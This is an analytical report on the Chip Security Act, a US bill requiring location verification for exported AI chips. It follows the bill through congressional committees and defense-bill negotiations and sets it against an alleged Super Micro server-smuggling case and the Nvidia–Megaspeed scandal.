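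The alleged scheme ran through a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Company-1 ordered servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. According to Fortune, the servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips.

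Prosecutors say Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in total in 2024 and 2025, though news reports and members' statements often treat that figure as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, reached China, and that amount covers only the weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. The full amount could be far higher, since they also allege that "massive quantities" went to China, but they have not put a figure on it.

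Cotton and Huizenga introduced their bills during those weeks. Even if Cotton's bill had become law the day he introduced it, its location requirement would not have been due until November 2025, too late to stop those shipments.

Huizenga's office cited the charges in its announcement of the committee vote as proof that smuggling networks were getting past existing controls. Bloomberg Government wrote that the case had given the bill "new urgency". The day before the markup, the Justice Department accused three people in a smaller case of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through Thailand, as the Washington Examiner reported in *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). Neither case explains why the bill was on the agenda, because FDD Action was already expecting a markup on 3 March, but they probably made it harder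 for a doubtful member to vote no.

### Whether location checks would have caught it

The answer depends on which mechanism Commerce chose.

A required attestation would probably have failed. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records to show that Company-1 was the end user. People willing to do that would presumably have signed a false attestation too. This might have given prosecutors another charge to bring, but it would not have shown where the servers were.

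An ordinary audit might well have failed too, because the defendants allegedly prepared for one by filling storage sites with thousands of dummy servers. Super Micro's compliance staff carried out an audit in August 2025, after real servers had already gone to China. Surveillance cameras later recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and putting them on the dummies.

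An inspector could have exposed the dummies quite easily by trying to switch them on, because they would have failed to start. The audit checked boxes and labels instead. Even the surprise visits that Rehman wants could have failed if the dummies were already in place and the inspector only read serial numbers.

Pings would have had the best chance of exposing the smuggling. The warning would have been missing replies from Southeast Asia, which is not how supporters usually describe pings working. The smugglers' customers could have kept the real chips offline, so no reply would have come from China. Company-1 also had an excuse for the missing replies, because it was supposedly keeping the servers in a warehouse, and a boxed server cannot answer a ping.

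A deadline for the first reply would deal with that excuse. If Commerce had required every server to report within 60 days of delivery, servers delivered on 1 May 2025 would have been overdue by 30 June, at least a month before the August audit. The $510 million worth of equipment would already have been gone, but Super Micro or Nvidia could have refused to supply more until Company-1 produced the missing machines. Because Company-1 kept ordering over two years, this could have prevented a large part of the alleged diversion. The March text allows Commerce to set such a deadline but does not require one.

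It would also matter who received the results. Liaw was a senior vice president and director of the company that sold the servers. If its sales staff had run the checks, an insider might have been able to explain away the failures. But the alleged scheme depended on deceiving the company's compliance team, which suggests that the defendants did not control that team. Having Nvidia run the landmark servers would add further protection, since Nvidia would see any failure to respond without relying on the server maker.

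Under the introduced bill, Super Micro could have argued that it had no legal duty to report, because Company-1 may not have needed a license to receive chips in Southeast Asia in 2025. The committee's text would let Commerce demand the information anyway, but someone in the department would first have to know to ask for it.

So the case supports requiring pings with a deadline, or audits that test the machines. It gives much less support to a law that would accept paperwork or a warehouse walk-through, as this one could.

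### After the vote

After a House committee orders a bill reported, it still has to file a written report, which normally explains the bill and includes a cost estimate. The clerk then places the bill on a calendar of measures ready for the floor. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* omitted these steps when it said that the bill "now heads to the full House".

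The Congressional Budget Office published its cost estimate on 1 May. Federal law requires the office to flag bills that impose large costs on private companies, and it judged that this bill's costs would fall below the threshold of $214 million a year. But it counted only the cost of giving Commerce information on request. It left out the cost of the security mechanisms for licensed exports, because that law does not treat a new condition on an export license as a mandate. The estimate is therefore almost no guide to what the bill would cost Nvidia or its customers.

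The Foreign Affairs Committee had still not filed its report when Don Bacon became a cosponsor on 12 May. LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB3447* showed the March vote as the latest action on 22 June. By early December 2026 there was no public record of a written report, calendar listing or floor vote, and there is no public sign that Huizenga or Mast asked House leaders for a floor vote. The committee returned to the subject on 14 July, but only for another oversight hearing, where Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testified about the bureau's next budget.

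House leaders could have used the fast procedure to bring the bill to a floor vote without a committee report, and a bill with no recorded opposition in committee was a natural candidate. The sponsors may have thought House passage would gain them little, since the bill would then have gone to Senate Banking, where Cotton's version had waited for more than a year. By mid-July, according to the report that Senator Jim Banks's office posted, the sponsors' best prospect was the Senate's defense bill.

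## The Senate Banking Committee, where the bill had no markup

The Senate Banking Committee received Cotton's bill on 8 May 2025, the day he introduced it, and there is no record of any formal action on it since. Tim Scott, the chairman, did not publicly support the bill until 3 December 2026, after a month of scandal at Nvidia. The committee responded to the scandal with letters, a hearing and a vote on a subpoena, but did not take up the bill.

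### Why the bill went to Banking, and what a chairman can do

The Senate refers a bill to a committee according to the bill's main subject. The Chip Security Act works by putting conditions on exports, and the Senate's standing rules list export controls among the Banking Committee's subjects, along with banks, deposit insurance and housing. The bill therefore went to Banking, although its requirements for what a computer chip must be able to do might also suggest the Commerce or Armed Services committee.

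Scott could have held a hearing on the bill, negotiated a substitute with Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, scheduled a markup, or done nothing. A chairman who likes a bill but doesn't want a markup can let the full Senate take it up by unanimous consent or, as Scott eventually did, agree to put it in a larger bill.

If the chairman won't schedule a meeting, three committee members can request a special one, and if the chairman still doesn't call it, a majority of the committee can. The bill's ten cosponsors on the committee would have needed three more members for a majority, and there is no sign that any of them tried to force a meeting.

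A tracking site's copy of the U.S. Senate record for S. 1705, dated 13 June 2026, still lists the referral as the latest action. Another site's copy of Senate data, made ten days earlier, lists no hearing, committee meeting, report or amendment for the bill. A markup after June is very unlikely, because Scott, the chairman, would hardly have held one without showing what he thought of the bill, and Political Wire quotes Politico's report that he signaled his support "for the first time" on 3 December.

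### Nvidia and the committee before the scandal

On 3 December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and then, separately, the committee's Republicans behind closed doors, according to Fortune (2025). Technology executives were seeking favorable federal policies at the time, including permission for limited chip sales to China. There is no public account of whether location checks came up. Huang testified in public a year later.

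Warren tried to question Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in public in June 2026, four months after she cosponsored Cotton's bill. She invited him to an AI hearing on 11 June to give Nvidia's views on export controls and describe its business in China, in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Huang declined and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Warren replied that "the American people deserve answers in a public forum", in a statement reproduced as Mass Insider's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026).

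NVIDIA's CEO later had a private dinner with Republican senators. Warren also objected to the dinner, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), and asked why he couldn't find an hour to answer questions from Congress in public.

As the senior member of the minority, Warren could not issue a subpoena alone, so she could do little more than complain. Scott had more power, but there is no sign that he used it in June. When he wrote to Huang five months later and mentioned subpoenas, Huang agreed to come.

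### Possible reasons for the lack of a markup

Scott has given no public reason for leaving the bill alone, so any explanation is inference.

White House opposition is an unlikely reason for the lack of a markup, because the administration had itself recommended location verification. It was much less friendly to limits on chip sales. Faisal reports that Nvidia lobbied in 2025, with White House backing, to get one such measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defense package. Jim Banks of Indiana, who wrote that measure, sits on the Banking Committee and could have offered it as an amendment during a markup of Cotton's bill. Scott may have wanted to spare his party a vote on it.

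Industry lobbying may also have contributed to the lack of a markup. The chip industry's main trade group came out against the bill in March 2026, and Huang had direct access to the committee's Republicans. But nothing shows that Scott acted on the industry's advice, and seven of those Republicans cosponsored the bill anyway.

By the summer of 2026, there was also a simpler reason for the lack of a markup. The sponsors were trying to put the bill into the defense package, where it would need Scott's consent but not a committee vote, so he could wait to see what the negotiators produced. This explains well why there was no markup in the last few months, but not why there was none in the year before.

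Without a markup, senators on the committee never had to decide in public whether an audit was an acceptable substitute for a ping, or whether Commerce should keep a record of where chips are. The House committee adopted an amended text, but the only version with a bill number in the Senate is still the one Cotton introduced.

### Reports about Megaspeed, and Scott's letters

The events that changed Scott's conduct began with news reports about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. Huang had not disclosed a personal relationship with one of its former executives, whom US officials reportedly suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang has since testified that he did not believe she was a spy and that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information.

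The allegations that mattered more to the committee concerned Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. In *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, Lotz and Pantazi (2026) summarize two reports by their outlet, Axios. On 10 November, Axios reported that a highly classified memo warning about Huang's relationship had reached Lutnick. The next day, it reported that people in the administration increasingly believed he was delaying action against Megaspeed.

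On television, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave some support to the second report. He said Treasury and other departments agreed that Megaspeed belonged on a list of companies that pose national-security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen". This was an unusually public complaint by one cabinet member about another's department, but it doesn't establish why Commerce had not acted.

Huang resigned on 12 November. The same day, Scott asked him and Lutnick to testify on 3 December and warned that the committee would otherwise use "all tools at our disposal, including subpoenas" (Carter, 2026, *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick, Huang to testify*). Scott told Lutnick that the hearing was necessary because Commerce writes and enforces the export rules. John Kennedy of Louisiana and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, two committee Republicans close to Trump, also called for testimony. A White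 House official said Trump had complete confidence in Lutnick.

House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that day that there was a growing consensus in Congress for limits on chip exports to China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among at least four bills that lawmakers were pushing. None of the four was new, so the scandal's main effect was to make party leaders more willing to act.

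Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after 11 days. It said that his return posed no national-security risk and that it had relied on "input from senior levels" of the government. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked what that judgment was based on, and Warren called the decision reckless. Trump told CNBC he did not think the board would have brought Huang back without him. Several lawmakers said the reinstatement made tighter chip controls more urgent, according to VoteWiser's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*, a repost of an article from The Next Web.

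Scott also had less to gain from further delay, though he hasn't said that this affected his decision. If the Chip Security Act dies with this Congress, the next chair of Senate Banking will probably be one of its cosponsors. Cramer told Politico on 24 November that "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" and some Banking Republicans would keep pressing Nvidia even if Republican interest faded under pressure from Trump, Talking Points Memo reported. He appears to have been looking ahead to January, when Democrats take control of Congress.

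### What Huang said on 3 December

House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee for almost four hours, at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage". Scott had endorsed the chip bills for the defense package shortly before the hearing, so Huang's answers there cannot have persuaded him.

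Scott told Nvidia to preserve all its documents on the matter. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott also asked whether "supposedly American companies" can be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". The Chip Security Act would provide one form of such oversight by requiring checks on chips long after their sale. In her opening statement, Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China. Nvidia maintained after the hearing that it had complied with export-control law.

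Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China, but placed the problem further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers that build them into servers, which then go to data centers and cloud companies. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, and that he did not believe Megaspeed had done so.

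Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more cautious about Megaspeed. He put his belief about the company in the past tense, acknowledged that recent reports had raised further questions, and said Nvidia was still investigating. He also said that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, which does not address what Nvidia should have suspected. Patience, a technology commentator who watched the whole hearing, noted that Huang repeatedly could not recall when he learned that Megaspeed was on Nvidia's no-sell list.

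Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how Nvidia oversaw companies that rent out computing power, including to customers with possible links to China's military. Huang answered that those users were "not my customers" and that knowing the end user was a real problem (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). This weakens his assurance about Nvidia's own customers, because a company that struggles to know who ends up using its chips cannot be very sure who passed them on. The bill would not help with rented computing power, because location checks cannot detect it.

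Huang presented Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that Nvidia had announced a year earlier, as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had said it would require certain cloud customers outside the United States to use it. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. Patience says it covers more than 100,000 data-center chips.

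The new requirement makes the tool less voluntary, but Huang told the committee that not every customer or country would accept the software. Supporters of the bill can argue that this shows the need for a legal requirement, since the customers who refuse most need checking. The industry can cite it as evidence that buyers will resent being tracked and may look for chips elsewhere. Both are probably right about some buyers, but Huang gave no figures for either group.

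He also conceded in writing that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. Nvidia has created posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and its board has formed a committee on national security and export controls. These changes are useful, but Nvidia can reverse them, and they give BIS no right to the location data.

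Huang's position on the Chip Security Act is still unclear. The sharpest exchange about legislation concerned chip sales and a different bill, Banks's own. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. The exchange suggests that Nvidia's public opposition had softened, but Huang did not commit to supporting any bill.

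Warren, who supports all three chip measures, summed them up by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so that the government could tell which country it went to. The House committee's text does not require a tag on every chip.

Warren also asked whether anyone in the government had investigated. Huang said he did not recall federal officials asking him about smuggling and that, as far as he knew, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That statement is less reassuring if investigators never asked for records, since they would have had little chance to find such evidence.

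Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican who had cosponsored Cotton's bill, told Huang that he did not believe anything Huang said, and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Scott and Warren signaled they were open to the idea.

### The subpoena for Lutnick

Lutnick did not appear on 3 December. According to Lotz and Pantazi, he agreed on 2 December to testify publicly on the 17th, but only after repeated negotiations with Scott, threats of a subpoena and White House involvement.

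Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican and another cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, did not want to rely on that promise. After senators finished questioning Huang, Tillis moved to authorize a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear. He complained that Lutnick had indicated within roughly the past day that he would not come, and said this had led to "two more holds for Commerce positions". A hold is a senator's notice that he will object to a quick vote, in this case on nominees to Lutnick's department.

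Scott read out the motion, and the committee approved it by voice vote with no audible opposition. The motion lets him issue the subpoena without asking the committee again, but only if Lutnick misses the hearing. Lutnick wrote online that day that he would attend.

The vote has no legal connection to the bill, but the allegations behind the vote bear on how well the bill would work, because the House committee's text leaves so much to the Commerce Department. If Bessent's account is right, Commerce had not acted against Megaspeed even though it already had the power to do so and other departments agreed. A failed ping would give Commerce better information but would not make it act.

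Kim also said that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had testified on 2 December that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before it issued them, and that he had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Agencies often consult industry on technical rules, and Commerce would need Nvidia's help to write workable ones for location checks. Sharing drafts with the companies the rules are meant to restrict is much harder to defend. If Kim's account is accurate, senators have good reason to write more of the requirements into the statute and leave less to Commerce.

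Lutnick's testimony may come too late for that. As of 3 December, negotiators were expected to release the final defense bill within days, and the hearing is on 17 December.

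## The first attempt: the fiscal 2026 defense bill

Bill Huizenga tried to add the Chip Security Act to the House's fiscal 2026 defense bill, H.R. 3838, at the end of August 2025. The House passed the defense bill without it on 10 September. The Senate included another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, in its version of the defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December after Nvidia and the White House opposed it.

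### How an outside bill reaches the House floor

The Armed Services Committee writes the House's defense bill, but the Rules Committee decides which amendments the full House may vote on. Members must send their amendments to the Rules Committee by a deadline. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 2255* (2025), a notice for an unrelated bill on police weapons, gives the usual instructions. The Office of Legislative Counsel, the House's drafting lawyers, should prepare the text, and the member then submits it through the committee's website.

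The committee next writes a resolution, known as a rule, that lists the amendments the House will consider. The Speaker chooses the majority party's nine members on the 13-seat committee, so the list largely reflects what House leaders want.

The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 3838* (2025) lists amendments to the bill with filing numbers up to at least 1,148. The committee allowed 298, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), so it left out about three in four.

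Under the terms in the House Rules Committee's *House Report 119-255* (2025), each amendment on the list could have ten minutes of debate, and nobody could amend it. The rule also waived procedural objections, so an opponent could not have an amendment thrown out for having too little to do with defense. The Armed Services chairman could combine many amendments into a bundle for a single vote. The first bundle passed by voice vote, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 3838*, a guide for members.

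### Huizenga's amendment

The Rules Committee's website holds two versions of the Chip Security Act from that August. One is the July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). It names no member and doesn't mention the defense bill. It is a freestanding bill with tracked changes still showing, which is an odd format for a submitted amendment.

The other version, from the U.S. House, carries Huizenga's name and would have added the act to title XVII of H.R. 3838. The two texts match so closely that Huizenga's office almost certainly filed both.

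| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August, 11:26 a.m. | Someone uploads the July draft |
| 28 August, late afternoon | The deadline for amendments apparently passes |
| 29 August, 10:52 p.m. | House lawyers date a version written as an amendment, under Huizenga's name |
| 31 August | Huizenga's version goes onto the website |
| 8 September | Members are still replacing amendments they filed earlier |
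| 9 September | The Rules Committee reports its list, and the House adopts it |
| 10 September | The House passes H.R. 3838 |

The committee marked an amendment stamped 6:34 p.m. on 28 August as late, but not one stamped 4:33 p.m., which suggests that the deadline fell between those times. Huizenga's office therefore seems to have uploaded the draft it had in order to meet the deadline, then replaced it once the lawyers had written a proper amendment. Many members revised their amendments after filing, so this would have been normal.

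Neither version has an amendment number. The committee appears to have numbered amendments in the order they arrived, and number 384, a study of military dental clinics, is timestamped about a minute after the July draft. The chip amendment was therefore probably number 383 or slightly lower.

The amendment probably never got a vote. The House adopted the rule 210–207, according to the legislative tracker LegiList, and passed the defense bill 231–196 the next day, according to the Congressional Record. *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025), published by the law firm Akin on the day of passage, noted that the bill did not include the Chip Security Act. The Rules Committee most likely left the amendment off the list, since a proposal with support from both parties would have had a good chance of passing in one of the bundles. Huizenga could also have withdrawn it.

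Democrats on the Rules Committee moved to add several amendments that its Republican majority had excluded. A motion to allow an amendment extending visas for Afghans failed 4–9, but three Republicans joined the Democrats in voting 7–4 to allow an amendment from Gregory Meeks to repeal two authorizations for war in Iraq. Nobody seems to have moved to add the chip amendment.

The AI provisions that passed were much milder. Akin mentions two, neither of which would put a new obligation on chip companies. One would require the Pentagon to report each year on its own use of AI, and the other would require it to analyze the tools available against hostile AI.

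### The Senate's version

Senators can file an amendment to the defense bill without a committee's permission, but filing doesn't guarantee that the Senate will consider it. When Brian Schatz of Hawaii filed one on AI reliability research in July 2025, it was numbered, printed and ordered "to lie on the table", as the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments* (2025) shows. An amendment on the table stays there unless the Senate agrees to take it up, and most are never taken up.

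The better route is the manager's amendment, a large package that the Armed Services chairman negotiates with the committee's senior member from the other party. On 4 September the chairman, Roger Wicker, proposed adding several export-control and sanctions provisions, including the GAIN AI Act, to the Senate's bill, S. 2296, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

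It is unclear whether Cotton or another senator filed the Chip Security Act as an amendment to S. 2296. No chip-location amendment appears to have come to a vote, and nothing suggests that Wicker's package included the act. Cotton sat on the Armed Services Committee and was well placed to ask for its inclusion, but the Senate version of the act had only three cosponsors when Wicker proposed his additions.

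By 9 October, the Senate was considering the package from Wicker and Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, as a replacement for the whole bill (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate added amendments and passed the amended version that night by 77–20.

Two of those additions show that measures on Banking Committee subjects could get into a defense bill. PolicySoup's tracker list, *S. 2296 (119th) Congressional Activities*, records that the Senate accepted by voice vote a housing amendment from Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, and another from John Cornyn on sanctions and American investment in China. Scott was evidently willing to use the defense bill for measures he cared about, but he gave no sign in 2025 that location checks were among them.

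### The GAIN AI Act

Jim Banks's measure, the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required chipmakers to offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It mainly dealt with who could buy chips, unlike the Chip Security Act, which dealt with what happened to them after the sale.

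Supporters argued that the chips were scarce. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said every advanced chip sold abroad was one that the United States couldn't use for its own research and growth. Microsoft also supported the measure, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). As one of the largest buyers of AI chips, it stood to gain from priority access.

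Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the GAIN AI Act. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that American buyers faced no shortage, and that the act would ration chips that the rules otherwise let Chinese customers buy. To support the first point, it quoted Nvidia: "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world". Nvidia knew its own orders better than anyone, but it also had the most to lose if Congress decided there was a shortage.

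The White House joined the opposition in September. David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to remove the measure. According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration worried that the measure would undermine its strategy of flooding world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. The law firm Mintz (2025) contrasted Congress's interest in tighter controls with the administration's interest in deregulation and exports.

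Senators kept the measure in the bill they passed two weeks later. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that Carson's group called this a major win. But the House version had no equivalent, so whether the measure survived depended on the negotiators.

Congress left the measure out of the defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported the decision on 3 December 2025, two days before it expected the final text to come out. Jensen Huang was in Washington that day to see President Trump and members of Congress. The House did not vote on the measure, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* presented the outcome as a House rejection that followed Huang's meetings. The visit may have helped Nvidia, but the White House had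 already been working against the measure for more than two months.

Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reported that supporters of tighter controls would next turn to the SAFE Act, a separate bill to restrict chip sales to China.

### The final law

The president signed the defense bill on 18 December 2025, and it became Public Law 119-60. The negotiators had put their text into S. 1071, an unrelated Senate bill, so neither H.R. 3838 nor S. 2296 became law under its own number.

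The law did not include the Chip Security Act, and it is very unlikely to contain a smaller requirement to locate exported chips. Three months later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on a bill to create such a requirement, and in July 2026 the report that Senator Jim Banks's office posted described the act as a candidate for the next defense bill. The sponsors would have had less reason to keep pushing for the act if they had already won part of what they wanted.

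Export controls on chips did worse in the final negotiations than limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Nextgov's sources expected the investment provision to survive, and it did. Scott's housing package did not, so even a chairman's amendment could fail in negotiations with the House.

### Why the Chip Security Act failed

No one involved appears to have publicly explained why the attempt failed. The Rules Committee turned away most of the amendments it received, so exclusion alone doesn't show that anyone objected to this one. Several explanations are possible, some better supported than others.

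The best-documented problem is that the text wasn't ready. The version Huizenga filed on 31 August still had "Discussion Draft" at the top. It called for a yearly assessment of foreign competitors, but the first deadline read "Not later than ??". Since the rule barred changes on the floor, someone would have had to fill such gaps before the committee printed its list.

Huizenga had about a week to do that, and other members were correcting their amendments until the day before the committee reported. Adding the missing dates would not have taken long. The larger problem was that the sponsors hadn't settled what the bill should require, and they later rewrote its central provision before the March 2026 markup. House leaders had little reason to give floor time to new duties for the chip industry while the sponsors were still negotiating them.

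The lack of a markup probably hurt for the same reason, since a markup would have forced the members to agree on a text. But it can't be the whole explanation. The Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, and Akin also lists that bill among the measures missing from the House's version. The comparison is weak because the bill's supporters may never have offered it as an amendment. The Rules Committee also accepted some substantial outside measures, including a reauthorization of the Coast Guard and federal recognition for the Lumbee Tribe of North Carolina.

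Objections from the committees with authority over export controls are plausible but hard to document. Neither Brian Mast of House Foreign Affairs nor Scott had endorsed the bill, but neither is known to have opposed its inclusion. Their silence could have been enough to keep it out. Huizenga's amendment gave the Pentagon no guaranteed role, so the Armed Services leaders had little stake in it, and pushing it through would have strained their relations with two other committees. The GAIN AI Act shows that a measure on chip exports could enter the Senate's version when the Armed Services chairman wanted it there.

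There is a little more evidence for industry opposition as an explanation. Trade associations had asked the Foreign Affairs Committee in July to consider other approaches. But Nvidia's public opposition that autumn was directed at the GAIN AI Act, and the Semiconductor Industry Association did not announce its opposition to the Chip Security Act until March 2026. There is no evidence that either Nvidia or the association asked House leaders to keep Huizenga's amendment off the floor.

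The White House is the least likely cause. The administration recommended location verification in July 2025, and Akin's report of Sacks's campaign against the GAIN AI Act came more than two weeks after the House passed its bill. Officials who wanted to sell more chips abroad may have disliked any new condition on exports, but there is no public record of them objecting to this bill.

The Chip Security Act was apparently in neither chamber's version when the negotiators met, so someone would have had to persuade them to add it. Even the GAIN AI Act, which was already in the Senate's text, was left out. But the GAIN AI Act would have restricted sales that the administration wanted to allow, whereas the Chip Security Act would have let them go ahead with a location check on the chips. If Huizenga had got his amendment into the House bill, the White House might have been much less willing to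 help Nvidia remove it.

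## The second attempt: the fiscal 2027 defense bill

Supporters of the Chip Security Act had a stronger case in 2026 than the year before. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a text 42–0, and senators were signing on quickly. Supporters still failed to get the act into the House's defense bill. In the Senate, they got it into a package of amendments, but Democrats voted against opening debate on the underlying bill. The act seems to have entered the final negotiations without a vote by either full chamber.

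On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, gave his consent, reportedly the last the act needed. Negotiators do not appear to have released a final text as of 5 December 2026, so the version of the act they have chosen is not yet public.

### Two committee bills and a filing deadline

The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800 by 44–12 shortly before midnight on Thursday 4 June, after 14 hours of debate on about 900 amendments, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14-hour debate* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own bill 18–9 the following week. MeriTalk dates that vote 12 June, while Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) puts it on Wednesday, which would be 10 June. Roger Wicker sent the bill, S. 4784, to the full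 Senate on 15 June, according to its printed text, the committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The nine no votes, a third of the committee, were an early sign that the bill would be harder to pass than most.

Neither committee's bill appears to have contained the Chip Security Act, since its supporters spent the next few weeks trying to add it to both.

On 17 June advocates of tighter controls published FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), which urged Congress to put several export-control provisions into the defense bill. The letter's references include a Bloomberg item from December 2025 about a US smuggling investigation of Nvidia's biggest buyer in Southeast Asia, presumably Megaspeed. The information was therefore public almost a year before it became a scandal. In the accompanying press release, FDD Action (2026) argued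 that China was closing the gap in AI through smuggling, rented computing power, its own chip production and "distillation attacks" (training a model on a rival model's outputs). Location checks would address only smuggling.

House members had until 5 p.m. the next day to submit amendments. By then Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, had filed amendment 49, which appears to be his AI Overwatch Act. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists the amendment under 37 names, including Huizenga and four Democrats. One of the four was Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee.

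Huizenga filed the Chip Security Act separately. The version on the Rules Committee's website is timestamped 8:43 p.m. on Sunday 28 June, ten days after the deadline, so it probably replaced an earlier submission, as his August version had the year before. Mast (2026) revised his amendment that evening too. Huizenga's amendment would have gone at the end of subtitle A of title XVII, and Mast's at the end of subtitle B.

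### What Huizenga asked the House to add

The June text keeps the March requirement almost word for word but adds a study before it. The table shows the deadlines that would apply if the president signed the text on 31 December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce begins a study of possible mechanisms and their costs | At once | 31 December 2026 |
| Commerce reports its recommendations to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
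| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and imposes the requirement | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of improvements | Two years | 31 December 2028 |

The industry wanted an evaluation before any mandate, and this provides one without moving the one-year deadline. That leaves Commerce only about three months to finish the rule after proposing it, which is quick for a technical regulation that affects companies in dozens of countries.

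The study could also weaken the requirement. Under the House text, Commerce must require verification only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in its own report. If the report recommended little beyond paperwork, the rule could require little more. The recommended mechanisms must be affordable and must "effectively detect diversion and smuggling." The second condition offers some protection, but Commerce would judge whether the mechanisms meet it.

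Under another addition, Commerce would have to explain how the requirement applies in countries with strict rules on privacy or on sending data abroad, and be flexible where local law calls for it. This flexibility is reasonable for a data center that local law prevents from answering a foreign server, but it also gives a government that dislikes American tracking a reason to pass such a law.

The July 2025 draft allowed only American companies and their subsidiaries to certify their own chips. The June text also allows any company the Secretary finds "reliable" to do so, which could include foreign companies. The drafting is muddled, because the safeguards still refer only to companies with US headquarters. They should apply to every company that certifies its own chips, since Megaspeed would once have looked reliable on paper.

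The June text defines a "destination of concern" as any country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary names. The requirement does not cover central processors, network switches, or chips inside the United States.

Huizenga also added a requirement for an annual Pentagon report on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI and exploits American and allied chips. This provision is unfinished too, with one sentence stopping at the word "including". But the report would go to the Armed Services committees, which had little stake in the 2025 version, and the requirement made the text look more like part of a defense bill.

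### The House left the act out

House leaders first tried to bring up the defense bill on 30 June, but the House voted down the resolution setting the terms of debate, according to LegiList (2026). They succeeded in July with a new resolution from the House Rules Committee that also covered a budget resolution.

E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reported that the Rules Committee allowed votes on more than 300 amendments. The House Republican Cloakroom's floor guide, *H.R. 8800*, suggests that neither chip amendment was among them. It lists one amendment from Huizenga, number 166, on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, and two from Mast, numbers 188 and 189, on service members' leave and workload.

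The House did accept some milder measures on chips. It agreed by voice vote to Darin LaHood's amendment 175, which would stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made silicon carbide semiconductors, and to an amendment from Erin Houchin of Indiana asking the Pentagon to assess how secure AI data centers are against foreign spies. Neither would require anything new of AI chip exporters.
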